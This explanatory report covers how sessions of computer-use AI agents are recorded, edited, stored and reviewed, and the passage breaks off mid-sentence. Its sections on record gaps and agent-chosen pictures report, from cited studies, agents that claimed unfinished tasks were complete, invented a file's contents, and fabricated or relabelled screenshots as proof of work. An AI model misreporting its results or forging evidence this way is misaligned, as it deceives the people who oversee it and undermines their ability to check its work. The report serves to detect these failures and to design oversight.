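The order could change with different assumptions. Video compression stores mainly the differences between frames, so an hour of a nearly still screen may need much less than 1 megabit per second. Below about 0.4 megabits per second, the video is smaller than the 300 larger screenshots. Saving a PNG every second takes more than twice as much space as the video because each PNG stores the whole screen.

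Screenshots also take more storage if they are saved before the program shrinks them for the model. At the full 3456×2234 pixels of a MacBook Pro screen, the 300 screenshots would take about 695 megabytes, more than eight times as much as at 1280×720. A team could save full-size screenshots only for steps that submit a form or spend money.

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 82 terabytes would cost about 1,650 dollars a month, and storing 15 terabytes about 300 dollars. Many companies that handle 1,000 long runs a day will worry more about the personal data in the recordings than about the storage cost.

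### Where products keep recordings, and for how long

Vendors differ widely in what they store themselves and what they leave to the customer.

| Product | Where the record is | How long it stays | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, detailed logs | The customer's Dataverse database | 7 days by default | Logs expire; administrators can change the period |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | A storage bucket that the customer chooses | AWS's guide states no period | The customer manages the files |
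| BrowserOS neo | A folder on the user's computer | Until the user deletes it | The user deletes the files |
| OpenAI ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | The conversation history | Until the user deletes the chat | OpenAI removes the screenshots within 90 days of deletion |
| OpenAI cloud browser | The help page does not specify | The help page states no period for screenshots | The user's data-control settings apply |

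In Copilot Studio, administrators can extend the seven-day retention period for logs to as long as 33,554,432 minutes, or almost 64 years. Entering 0 keeps the logs forever instead of turning storage off. This period doesn't cover the screenshots in the agent's transcripts, so a company that wants all screenshots deleted after a week has to deal with those separately.

With AgentCore Browser, the customer decides who can open the recording bucket and when to delete its contents. AWS's sample permissions let the recording service write, read and list files but not delete them. The guide mentions both an upload when the session ends and batches uploaded during the session, so it is unclear when the files arrive. A team can test this by stopping a browser abruptly and checking what reached the bucket.

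BrowserOS neo keeps its files on the user's machine, and its server accepts requests only from that machine. Other programs running under the user's account can normally still read the files, and an automatic backup may copy them elsewhere. OpenAI allowed a limited number of staff and outside service providers to view ChatGPT agent screenshots to investigate abuse, answer support requests or handle legal matters. They could also view screenshots to improve OpenAI's models, unless the user had opted out.

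Recordings often contain information about people who never used the agent. An agent that reconciles invoices may capture customers' names and bank details, and one that searches a mailbox for an order number may capture a colleague's sick note. If one of those people asks the company to delete their data, someone has to find it in the images from hundreds of recordings. A thief who copies the recordings gets all of this data, perhaps along with passwords from the action logs. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, so possible future use is a poor reason to keep every video. A team could delete routine recordings after 30 days and keep only those connected with a complaint or an open investigation.

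### What the EU AI Act requires

Some companies will have to keep logs for longer. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

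These duties depend on what the agent does. Ordering a door seal is not a high-risk use, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that opens applications on a recruitment site and ranks the candidates would probably count as high-risk.

The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law which took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

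Article 12 does not specifically require screenshots or video, so a company may be able to keep a detailed action log for six months and delete the pictures sooner, which would also reduce the amount of personal data it holds. This works only if the log records the necessary events without the pictures. If it lists only clicks at coordinates, a reviewer needs the pictures to tell which candidate the agent rejected, and could no longer do so if the company deleted them after seven days.

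## Checking what the record leaves out or shows wrongly

A recorder can work as configured and still miss the event that decides whether a task succeeded. To find such gaps, a reviewer can list what must be true for the task to succeed, then note the picture or log entry that supports each item, with its time. For the door seal, the list covers the quantity, version, price, delivery address and invoice. An item with no evidence, or only the agent's final message, needs another check.

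Some items on the list will have a misleading picture beside them. Besides masked fields and messages that appear and disappear between two pictures, five kinds of gap are worth checking for in separate passes through the list, because each leaves a different sign.

### Work done without a window

Many agents can run text commands in the operating system's shell or send requests directly to a service's programming interface. The agent ordering the seal could fetch the invoice and save it in the right folder with a single command. No dialog would open, and the screenshots before and after would be identical.

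Agents can do a lot of desktop work through commands and code, without seeing the screen. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, with an agent restricted to this method. Using GPT-5.5, it completed 79.1 percent of the tasks. The same model working from screenshots, with a mouse and keyboard, completed 77.3 percent and took about twice as many steps. A screen recording of the command-only agent could have shown an idle desktop much of the time.

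A new file or changed setting that no click in the screenshots accounts for is a sign that the record has left something out. Li and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to make a Linux desktop comply with a policy covering 12 settings. It changed one by clicking in a settings editor and most of the others with a batch of commands. Someone stepping through the screenshots would see the agent change one setting, and then a desktop that complied with the whole policy.

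A window can also display old contents. In another run, an agent edited a Word document through the shell and then opened it in LibreOffice Writer, which showed an earlier version from its cache. The agent concluded that the edit had failed, repeated it and overwrote the correct file with an outdated one. A reviewer with only the screenshot could easily have made the same mistake. A screenshot that contradicts a successful write in the log suggests that the window is showing old contents.

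### Changes after the last frame

The shop's confirmation page appears a second or two after the agent clicks "Place order". The shop may then charge the card, check its stock and book a courier. If the payment fails ten minutes later, the shop cancels the order and sends an email, but the recording has already ended.

The wording of the last page often hints at whether the task is finished. "We have received your order" confirms less than "Paid and dispatched", and words such as "pending", "processing" or "draft" mean that something still has to happen. A last frame taken within seconds of the last action is another reason to check again.

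Sometimes the record shows that a task is unfinished, but the agent reports that it is finished. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs that go wrong without any attack, gives the example of an order that remains a draft while the agent tells the user it has been submitted. In another example, three of five files upload successfully and the agent reports that all five did. The benchmark's labelling rules treat the action and the later report as separate steps. A reviewer can also separate them, and compare the agent's report with the result the software returned.

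### Content outside the picture

An ordinary screenshot of a browser shows only the visible part of one tab. A paid guarantee may be further down the checkout page with its box already ticked, and a second tab may contain another order. Signs of missing content include text cut off at the edge, a scroll bar that has not reached the bottom, and a heading such as "310 results" above six products. If the action log shows that the agent opened a new tab, the record should include screenshots of that tab.

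*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for checking agents' work. In one example, the final screen of a shopping run shows cheap shoes, but the page's accessibility tree lists other prices above the limit. The tree also shows that the page is a keyword search, not the category page the task called for. In a phone recording, the agent's well-written answer named a park, but a map 18 steps earlier showed a closer one. Two of the three automated judges used for comparison passed the phone run.

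A screenshot can show a control without making its state clear. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have turned on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. Its screenshot did not show whether the switch was on, and the agent had failed.

### Success messages for operations that failed

A program can report success for something it did not do. *SilentProbe* (2026) documents this in a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. Four requests returned HTTP code 200, the standard signal for success, with no error. For two of them, the service had discarded a badly formatted company-size range and returned the same 160,884 records. Most of the companies were outside the requested range. If an agent displayed these results on a tidy page, every screenshot would look normal.

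The identical totals are a sign that the filter did nothing, because the service would return the same number of results without it. Another request used a job title the service did not recognise and got zero results, which a careful reader would at least find odd.

A web page can show a change that hasn't been saved. *WebRISE* (2026) tested pages generated by language models and found, among other faults, a messaging page whose delete function did not remove the selected conversations and another page that never saved what the user had created. An established shop should be more reliable than a generated test page, but many ordinary sites also update the display before the server has accepted a change. Unless a later screenshot shows the page after a reload, the reviewer has only the updated display as evidence that the change was saved.

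Seeing an agent check its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) examined 581 runs in which an agent reported completion but the saved file failed verification. The agent had made some kind of check in 569 of them (98 percent). The counts do not distinguish poor reasoning from a lack of access to the result. The mapping program QGIS is an example of the access problem, because it has a function that sets a symbol's angle but none that reads it back.

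In the door-seal run, a PDF with the right name in the right folder may not be the real invoice. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a file, made up its contents, saved the result and reported success. An invoice number that does not match the order, or a file that appears without a download in the log, is a reason to check further.

### Changes by someone else in the same account

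Suppose a colleague notices the broken dishwasher and orders a seal from the same shop account while the agent is working. The order page now lists two seals but doesn't show which one the agent bought, so the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the agent ordered twice.

A change between two screenshots that no recorded action explains is a sign of an unrecorded action, but the shop's software can also cause such a change. Many shops merge a visitor's basket with a saved one at sign-in, so an old item could have joined the order in round 4 without anyone selecting it. A reviewer should check the times in the account's history. An order from 14:20 cannot belong to a run that ended at 14:05, unless the agent scheduled it.

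### How Warp edits its recordings

The gaps described so far can occur in an unedited recording. Editing often makes a video more pleasant to watch, but it also introduces other gaps. Warp, which makes a terminal program and runs coding agents in the cloud, documents its editing in unusual detail.

Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* describes how an agent tests software on an isolated desktop. Once the user approves computer use for the run, the agent starts the screen capture and tests the program. Warp's software tracks each successful interaction, including its start and end times and the pointer's path. When the agent stops the capture, the software cuts the idle periods, adds graphics that mark the clicks and keys, and uploads the video.

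| Choice | What it gains | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts and stops the capture | No footage of code compiling or other preparation | Failed attempts before the start, and anything that breaks after the stop |
| Software cuts idle time, thinking and network waits | A much shorter video | Slow responses, freezes and messages that appear during a wait |
| A "typing…" label stands for typed text | The label does not reveal passwords | The exact keys, if the program displays something different |
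| Graphics mark clicks, drags and shortcuts | A viewer can see a small pointer and invisible key presses | Small parts of the interface under the graphics |
| Capture ends at 10 minutes or 1 GiB | Predictable storage and processing | The end of a long test |
| Cancelling the conversation discards the recording | No uploads from abandoned runs | Whatever made the user cancel |

The time limit applies during capture, before the software removes the pauses. If the agent spends eight minutes thinking, the finished video may last only two minutes and still stop before the end of the test. A viewer would not suspect from its length that the capture had reached a limit. The size limit should matter less often, since a recording would have to average about 14 megabits per second to reach 1 GiB in ten minutes.

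Warp's software tracks successful interactions and keeps the footage from periods of interaction. A failed click could therefore disappear along with the waiting time around it, although Warp does not describe that case. The remaining footage plays at normal speed, so a program that took 30 seconds to respond may appear to respond at once.

The rule for cancelled conversations is the most awkward, because users are most likely to cancel when the agent is doing something alarming, and the video of that moment is then lost. If the editing software fails, the reviewer gets more evidence, because Warp uploads the original capture.

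Masking by label also protects less than it may seem to. It keeps typed text out of the graphics added to the video, but the video still shows the program's own display, so a name typed into an ordinary field should remain readable.

### Whether a video settles that a bug exists

Warp considers bug reports one of the best uses for these videos because a recording "either shows the bug or it doesn't". In its example, a user had reported that pressing Ctrl+C with a block of text selected didn't return the cursor to the prompt. In the video, a label shows the key press and the block stays selected. The example supports Warp's claim well because the fault is visible and occurs immediately after a single key press.

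A video that shows no bugs is weak evidence that there are none. A bug that loses data when the program closes may not show on screen, and a 20-second freeze may have been edited out. The agent may also have tested the wrong version or skipped a step before the recording began.

Intermittent bugs are harder still to check. If an unfixed bug appears in one attempt out of five, a single recording has an 80 percent chance of missing it. It takes 14 independent attempts to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5 percent (0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044). A better test of a claimed fix is to record the same steps on the old and new versions, with each version identified on the screen, and to repeat the steps until the bug's known frequency makes a miss unlikely.

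A video that shows a fault can still mislead about the cause. The program may be reacting to a setting on the test machine, or the agent may have pressed a different key from the one in the report. Warp's key labels help with the second problem.

### When the agent chooses the pictures

An agent can present a genuine success that is unrepresentative. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

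P(at least one good attempt) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A feature that works only 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance of working at least once in five attempts. If an agent records only a successful attempt, or attaches only the best recording, the video makes an unreliable feature look reliable. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because agents normally retry until something works.

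Current tools may not show the reader every capture. According to Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests*, up to ten screenshots are automatically added to a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review. When a user asks for captures in a chat message or an issue comment, the agent chooses the relevant ones. If it has delegated work to other agents, their captures stay with their own runs, so the person reading the message may never see a failure in those runs.

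In *Let your AI agent capture its changes with the Playwright CLI*, Deschryver (2026) describes a similar practice from a developer's point of view. His team's agents record a change to the interface, inspect every screenshot and fix any problems they find before presenting the result under the heading "Proof it works". The recordings have revealed jumping focus and flashes of empty content, which a still picture can miss. He believes the captures keep the agent honest, but offers no measurements. Fixing bugs before presenting the result also removes the evidence that they occurred.

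The agent also writes title cards for the video. In one of his examples, it writes that an item will be struck through and that the counter will show no items left. The cards make the video easy to follow, but a viewer watching the counter may overlook a broken button elsewhere. It makes sense to watch once without the cards, or at least to compare them with the original request.

Some agents have submitted false screenshots. Li and colleagues tested agents on 114 tasks that require both the screen and the command line. For many of these tasks, agents had to provide screenshots as proof. One agent could not open an astronomy program, so it drew its own images and submitted them as the program's display. Another cropped a picture of one dashboard panel and relabelled it as two others. In a third run, two supposedly different views of a circuit board were copies of the same file.

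Li and colleagues scored each run twice. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5 percent when the judge was given only the finished files, and 33.3 percent when it could also examine the action history and search for shortcuts. Fake images explain only part of that difference, because the shortcuts also included invented measurements. Across 1,735 failed runs by three models, the main fault in 17.6 percent was that the agent had made up images instead of capturing real ones.

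These agents had instructions not to fabricate screenshots and could submit a note explaining that one was missing. However, the benchmark gave them an unusually strong reason to produce a picture, because it deducted points for missing files. The judge was also a model, GPT-5.5, and a person spot-checked its judgments. The results show that agents fabricate screenshots under pressure, but not how often this happens in an office.

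Duplicate screenshots can be genuine rather than forged. In a puzzle-game task, an agent took three real screenshots after the game window had closed, and two were identical. The agent believed they were valid because it had checked only that the files existed.

### VeriCUA's test of screens against stored data

Sun and colleagues, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, used VeriCUA to measure how much a reviewer can gain from checking more than the pictures. VeriCUA is a verifier, a program that judges whether a run succeeded, and it starts after the agent has stopped.

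VeriCUA first inspects the machine or recording to find which programs and files are involved. It then splits the instruction into separate requirements and chooses a check for each. On a live machine, it can take a new screenshot, read files and query databases, but only with commands that do not change anything. Its software labels every finding by source. A screenshot taken after an action, or a saved file, counts as evidence of the result, but the agent's statement that it has finished counts only as a claim and cannot satisfy a requirement.

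Fixed rules then produce the verdict. On a live machine, a requirement is met if stored data confirms it once, and fails only if two separate checks refute it. If neither happens, VeriCUA abstains. Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model given only the instruction and the last screenshot, using Gemini 3 Flash for both. A false pass below means a failed run judged successful.

| Live test | Accuracy, last screenshot only | Accuracy, VeriCUA | False passes, last screenshot only | False passes, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
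|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 90.5% | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 73.4% | 79.5% | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 86.4% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

The false-pass columns show the share of failed runs that each judge wrongly passed, and the accuracy figures count every abstention as a failure verdict. This helps judges that abstain on ScienceBoard, where the agents succeeded in only 23.7 percent of runs, so a judge that failed every run would score 76.3 percent. The official answers also contain mistakes. Sun and colleagues believe that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes on OSWorld were real successes that the benchmark had marked as failures.

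When VeriCUA has only a recording, it searches forward for supporting evidence and backward for signs of failure, up to three times. It was right on 94.3 percent of recordings from AndroidWorld, 86.3 percent from OSWorld and 82.7 percent from WebArena, a set of website tasks. On a collection of difficult recordings, it was right on 70.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, scored 69.7 percent on that collection after a single reading. On the larger set from which the collection was drawn, Opus scored 89.7 percent and VeriCUA 87.2 percent.

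The higher figures for recordings do not mean that a recording works better than a live machine. When a recording doesn't settle the question, VeriCUA falls back on a quick first impression, but on a live machine it abstains, which counts as a failure. A test on live phones gives a fairer comparison because it changed only what VeriCUA could access. With the screen alone, VeriCUA decided 45 percent of runs and scored 77.0 percent. Adding stored data raised those figures to 82 percent and 90.5 percent, while false passes stayed at three. Stored data helped mainly by settling cases that VeriCUA could not decide from the screen alone.

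In two of the phone runs, data stored on the phone showed that both simpler verifiers were wrong. In one, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Both verifiers accepted the report, although the phone's media store contained all three clips. In the other, the agent had to queue songs in a particular order. Both verifiers failed the run, although the music player's database held the songs in the requested order.

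Few reviewers will have the full administrative rights that VeriCUA had on the test phones. No shop, for example, will give a customer's agent such rights to its order database. Even without that access, a recording can include more than images. On WebArena, adding accessibility trees to the screenshots raised the share of runs on which VeriCUA could reach a verdict from 33 to 75 percent, with no change in accuracy.

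### The check that closes each gap

A useful check gathers its evidence independently of the agent. *StateAct* (2026) gives a separate checker the instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's plan or explanation. The checker must find the actual file or calendar the user named, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created. *WebPageBench* (2026), which uses imitation shops and booking sites, judges success only from each site's event log.

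Comparing a site's records from before and after a run can reveal changes the task didn't call for. *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares a test site's database row by row and asks a model whether the differences match the task and include nothing else. An office can do a simpler version by saving the shop's order history and address book before the run and comparing them afterward. In a shared account, this shows an extra order but not who placed it, so the agent should have its own login where the shop allows one.

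*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes software that tests whether the number of search results is consistent with the filters. If a result fails twice, the software withholds it or attaches a warning, depending on how reliable the failed test is. A person can get some of the same benefit by repeating the search without the filter and comparing the totals.

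Reviewers need to check where the screenshots that an agent supplies came from. *CUA-SWE* (2026) links images to the calls and requests in which the agent obtained them. An image with no such link may be real, but it should not count as proof.

Stored data can also miss failures that appear only in the rendered output, so a reviewer who trusts a log over the screen may overlook them. For example, a database may contain the right invoice text while the PDF prints it in overlapping lines. *StatePortal* (2026) therefore requires its data checks to pass and adds a visual check.

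| Gap | Additional check | For the door seal |
|---|---|---|
| Work without a window | Read the shell and request logs; inspect the saved file or setting | Open the PDF from the Invoices folder and check when it was created |
| Changes after the last frame | Load the page again once processing should have finished | Check the next day that the order is paid and not cancelled |
| Content outside the picture | Capture the whole page or its accessibility tree, and list the open tabs | Read the full order summary, including extras below the total |
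| False success message | Confirm the result through another source | Match the invoice number and amount with the order page and the card statement |
| Someone else's change | Compare the account before and after, and check the login history | Look for other orders or address changes, and ask who was signed in |
| Edited recording | Keep the original capture and a list of the cuts | Check the time between "Place order" and the confirmation page |
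| Pictures chosen by the agent | Save and number every attempt, link each image to its capture, and repeat the test independently | Open the order page in a fresh browser instead of accepting the agent's screenshot |

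## Deciding which sessions to record and review

A reviewer might take ten minutes to check the door-seal order against the shop's order page, the card statement and the saved invoice. At that rate, an office with 1,000 runs a day would need 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts to check them all, so it has to choose which runs to check. Call centres, IT departments and a marketplace for freelancers already make similar choices about recordings of desktop work.

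### Call centres score a few calls per worker

Many call centres record the worker's screen along with the phone call. A supervisor or quality analyst typically reviews a few calls per worker each month, often picked at random, and scores them on a form. With the video, the reviewer can see the reason for a long silence, such as the worker searching for an order.

The scores help with coaching, but a handful of calls is too few to estimate well how often someone makes mistakes. If a worker mishandles 5 percent of calls and the analyst scores five of them, the chance of including at least one bad call is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Error rates are easier to estimate for agents in one respect, because a call centre has to divide its reviews among 200 people, while 1,000 reviewed runs of one agent are all evidence about the same software, as long as the model and its settings stay the same.

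France restricts how employers record workers' screens during phone calls. Freshfields' *Recording employees' computer screens and phone calls for training* summarises guidance from the French data protection authority, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL). The CNIL accepts combining screen video with call recordings for training, but considers it disproportionate for evaluating staff or investigating internal fraud. The video may cover only the relevant business program, and only from when the worker picks up the phone until they hang up. The CNIL in principle rules out combining screenshots with call recordings, because an isolated image may misrepresent the work.

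The CNIL also objects to recording everything when a part would do. Hogan Lovells' *Overview of the CNIL's enforcement actions in 2024* (2025) describes the CNIL's case against Cosmospace, an online clairvoyance service that recorded all its calls in full. For training, the CNIL considered occasional random recordings more appropriate. To prove that a customer had agreed to a contract, the company could record only the relevant part of the call, and only if it had no other proof, such as a written confirmation. An office that wants evidence of what its agent bought could similarly save screenshots only from the checkout page through the confirmation.

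### Administrators' sessions and robots' errors

Companies also record IT administrators, who can change or delete almost anything on a server. A privileged-access system makes them connect through a gateway that can save the screen and the commands they type. Security staff and auditors usually open a recording because of an alert, an incident or the sensitivity of the machine. Software can search the commands for signs of trouble, such as a new account or an erased log. The recordings help reconstruct a known incident. But if nobody opens the sessions that raised no alert, the recordings are poor evidence of how much misuse goes unnoticed.

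Recording at the gateway is worth copying for agents, because an administrator who connects through it cannot simply switch off the recorder before doing something improper. Warp's coding agent, by contrast, starts and stops its own recording.

Robotic process automation uses software robots to repeat scripted desktop work, such as copying invoice lines from one program to another. UiPath, which sells these robots, offers recordings of failed jobs and screenshots of errors. The engineer who maintains the script can use them to find the cause, such as a pop-up that covered a button. Reviewing takes little time because the engineer only looks at runs with errors. But this can miss mistakes that may not trigger an error, such as typing every amount into the wrong column.

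A scripted robot will usually repeat a mistake on every invoice with the same layout, so checking one invoice by hand should reveal it. An agent may take a different route through the same online shop each time, so one correct order is weaker evidence that the next will be correct. Agents also tend to look for a way around an obstacle where a script would stop, and they sometimes report success after failing. A team that saves screenshots only when the software reports an error will miss those runs.

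### How Upwork uses screenshots to support payment

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, keeps a Work Diary for people paid by the hour. When a freelancer turns on the time tracker, it takes about six screenshots an hour. It also counts clicks, scrolls and key presses, but Upwork says it does not record what they clicked or typed. An activity meter shows how many minutes of each ten-minute billing segment contained any activity.

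The client can look through the diary at any time and choose which parts to examine. According to Upwork's *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers*, the company guarantees payment only if the screenshots show work related to the contract, the freelancer has described the work in notes or labels, and activity is adequate. Hours the freelancer added by hand do not qualify. If a client disputes the hours, Upwork pauses the contract and gives the freelancer three days to respond. If the freelancer does not respond, Upwork investigates and protects the hours that qualify. Upwork's help pages give no figures for how often the screenshots settle a dispute or lead to a wrong decision.

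With six pictures an hour, a two-minute visit to another website has a 20 percent chance of appearing in one, if their timing is unrelated to the work. The activity counts can also mislead, and Upwork warns clients that phone calls, reading and thinking produce few clicks. The counts are even less useful for an agent, which can click steadily for an hour without making progress. The notes are more worth copying, because a reviewer who sees the instruction beside each picture can more easily tell whether a page belongs to the task.

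Freelancers can remove segments from the current week's diary, which gives them some control over private material. An office may want to let employees do the same when an agent's recording contains something personal. The log should then keep the run number and the reason for removal. Otherwise an employee could delete an embarrassing failure and make the agent look more reliable than it is.

### The 2017 study of web replay scripts

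Website owners use session replay to see where visitors get stuck. *No boundaries*, a 2017 study by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, shows how badly masking can fail. They examined seven companies that supply replay scripts and found these companies' services on 482 of the 50,000 most popular websites. They considered this a lower bound, partly because many scripts record only a sample of visits. The scripts sent page contents, mouse movements and typing to the replay company, including text that visitors never submitted.

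The researchers tested scripts from six of the companies on their own pages and also looked at live sites. All the services tried to leave out password fields, but they could record a password typed into an ordinary text box, which some mobile login forms use. FullStory, one of the services, recognised card-number fields by a label in the page's code and collected the number if the label was missing. The account page of Bonobos, a clothing shop, sent customers' full card numbers and security codes to FullStory character by character. By default, none of the services appeared to hide text displayed on the page.

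Walgreens, a US pharmacy chain, had manually masked much of the data in its session recordings. On its prescription form, it masked the patient's name, the doctor's name and the quantity, but not the drug. The patient's name had already leaked on an earlier page, so anyone with the recording could connect the patient to the drug. Walgreens also masked the selected answers to a set of identity questions, but the recorded mouse movements would probably have revealed them. Click coordinates in an agent's log can reveal masked answers in the same way.

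An office that records an agent has less control than Walgreens had. It cannot label the sensitive parts of a supplier's website and may not notice when the supplier redesigns a page, and its agent may visit sites nobody has checked. Englehardt and his co-authors recommended masking all input by default, then allowing fields known to be safe. Masking input doesn't hide text displayed on the page, so some sites may be unsuitable for recording at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Session Replay Scripts* advises website owners to choose suitable pages and keep reassessing the masking. The office could apply this advice by recording the agent in parts shops but not in the payroll system.

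A website can remove a recorder quickly once someone notices the problem. Stanford CIS reports that two readers of the study spotted FullStory on Gradescope, a website for grading coursework. The script was sending students' names, grades and instructors' comments to FullStory. Gradescope removed it within hours of hearing from the researchers. A shop's website may run a similar script, which can record what an agent types there regardless of what the office has masked in its own files.

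### Regulators' positions on screenshots of workers

The people whose data appear on an agent's screen have a privacy interest, and so does an employee working on the same computer, though the agent itself does not.

On 19 December 2024, the CNIL fined a French real estate company 40,000 euros in a case involving screenshots of workers. According to Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025), the company had monitored some of its remote workers with software from September 2021 to October 2022. Botchorichvili's *France* identifies the software as Time Doctor. Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that the software took screenshots every 3 to 15 minutes. It also measured periods without keyboard or mouse activity, and the company could cut workers' pay for those periods.

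The CNIL found no legal basis for this monitoring, because the intrusion outweighed the employer's interest in measuring working time and productivity. The company had also not told workers enough about the monitoring and had not done a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to the people concerned. Several people shared one administrator account, so nobody could trace who had viewed the data. The fine also covered cameras that continuously recorded images and sound on the company's premises, so we can't tell from it how much the CNIL would fine a company for screenshots alone.

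This ruling concerned near-permanent surveillance of people. It does not prohibit recording an agent on its own virtual machine, but the criticism of the shared account applies there too. Each reviewer should have a separate login, and the system should log which recordings they open. An office should avoid using the recordings to judge how quickly employees answer the agent's questions. Arthur Cox notes that the EU's AI Act has a high-risk category for AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

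In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023) accepts monitoring of workers if it is necessary and proportionate and respects their rights. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* warns that device monitoring, including screen capture, is likely to collect too much personal information, which could include emails about someone's health or to a trade union. The ICO adds that a customer's demand for monitoring is not enough to justify it, which matters if a client asks an office for recordings of everything its agents do. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act and may change.

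In one of the ICO's examples, a recruitment agency suspects that workers are passing secrets to a competitor. It first uses itemised call records, which don't contain the conversations, to narrow down the suspects, and then limits further monitoring accordingly. An office can choose recordings in the same way, by searching the computer-use agent's action log for outgoing messages or changed addresses and opening only the matching recordings.

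More recent French cases mainly concern cameras. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports that the authority sanctioned 16 organisations in 2025 over video surveillance of employees. In September 2025, it fined the Samaritaine department store 100,000 euros for cameras disguised as smoke detectors in its stockrooms, according to CNIL's *Hidden cameras* (2025). Neither publication sets out a rule for recordings of agents.

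### How many runs to pick at random

A random sample can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Suppose a share *p* of all runs failed. The chance that *n* random picks are all sound is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with repeated tests for an intermittent bug. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure, this must be no more than 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

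*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a failure rate of 5 percent, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the office needs 59 runs. At 1 percent, it is 298.1, so the office needs 299. The number of runs needed is approximately 3 divided by *p*.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If reviewers spot only 70 percent of them, *p* has to be replaced by 0.7 × *p*, which raises the numbers by more than 40 percent:

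| Share of runs that failed | Runs needed, perfect reviewer | Runs needed, reviewer who spots 70% | Hours for a perfect reviewer at 10 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 499 |

If a reviewer finds no failures in 59 random runs, other runs may still have failed, but a failure rate of 5 percent or more would probably have shown up. For small batches, the formula gives a larger sample than necessary. In a batch of 100 runs with five failures, 45 random picks are enough, because each successful run the reviewer sets aside raises the share of failures among the rest.

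Reviewers have to pick runs at random from the whole period, because agents' failures can cluster. If a shop redesigns its checkout on Tuesday afternoon, a sample of the first 59 runs on Monday will miss all the failures that the redesign causes. The draw must also include runs that a user cancelled or that have no recording. If a reviewer replaces a missing recording with the next available one, the sample will favour runs in which the recorder worked. A sample with no failures from one version of the model is limited evidence about the next version.

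### Adding the runs that could do most harm

Random sampling is a slow way to find a particular serious mistake. If a team randomly reviews 299 out of 1,000 runs, a run with a wrong payment has a 70 percent chance of not being reviewed. The team can therefore review every run in which the agent spent money, deleted something or sent a message to someone outside the company. It can also review runs with errors, unexplained gaps in the recording, or a site the agent had never used before.

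These rules depend on an action log that names the button clicked as well as its coordinates, and the rules must also cover shell commands and direct requests. Even then, they will miss some harmful actions. For example, a search for deletions might have missed OpenAI's early Operator model removing email labels in bulk, because the emails themselves were still there.

Suppose 60 of the day's 1,000 runs match the rules and three of those failed. Another seven failures are among the other 940 runs. The office can afford 120 reviews, which take 20 hours. Assuming that reviewers recognise every failure, the plans compare as follows:

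| Plan | Reviews | High-risk failures found, on average | Other failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks from all runs | 120 | 0.4 of 3 | 0.8 of 7 |
| All high-risk runs | 60 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| All high-risk runs plus 60 random picks from the rest | 120 | 3 of 3 | 0.4 of 7 |

The combined plan catches the three failures most likely to be expensive. It also provides 300 random reviews of ordinary runs in five days, just over the 299 needed to detect a failure rate of 1 percent. Without the random reviews, the office would not know whether its rules were missing a new kind of mistake. When a random review reveals one, the team can add a rule for it and search the old logs for similar runs.

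The office must not pool the two groups when it calculates the overall failure rate. Over seven such days, reviewers might find 21 failures in 420 high-risk runs and three in 420 ordinary ones. Together that is 24 out of 840, or 2.9 percent. But high-risk runs make up only 6 percent of the total, so each group's rate needs to count in proportion to its size:

0.06 × 21/420 + 0.94 × 3/420 ≈ 0.0097

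The estimated failure rate is therefore about 1 percent, a third of the pooled figure.

Random sampling also lets the office record less. Software can choose the sample before runs start, without telling the agent, and save pictures of only the ordinary runs it chose. High-risk runs are harder because nobody knows at the start whether the agent will delete a file. The recorder can hold the last few minutes of pictures in temporary memory and, if the log shows a risky action, save them along with everything that follows. Otherwise it discards them. This still captures personal data for a short time, and it works only if the rules detect the action when it happens.

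For the office with the broken dishwasher, the policy might look like this:

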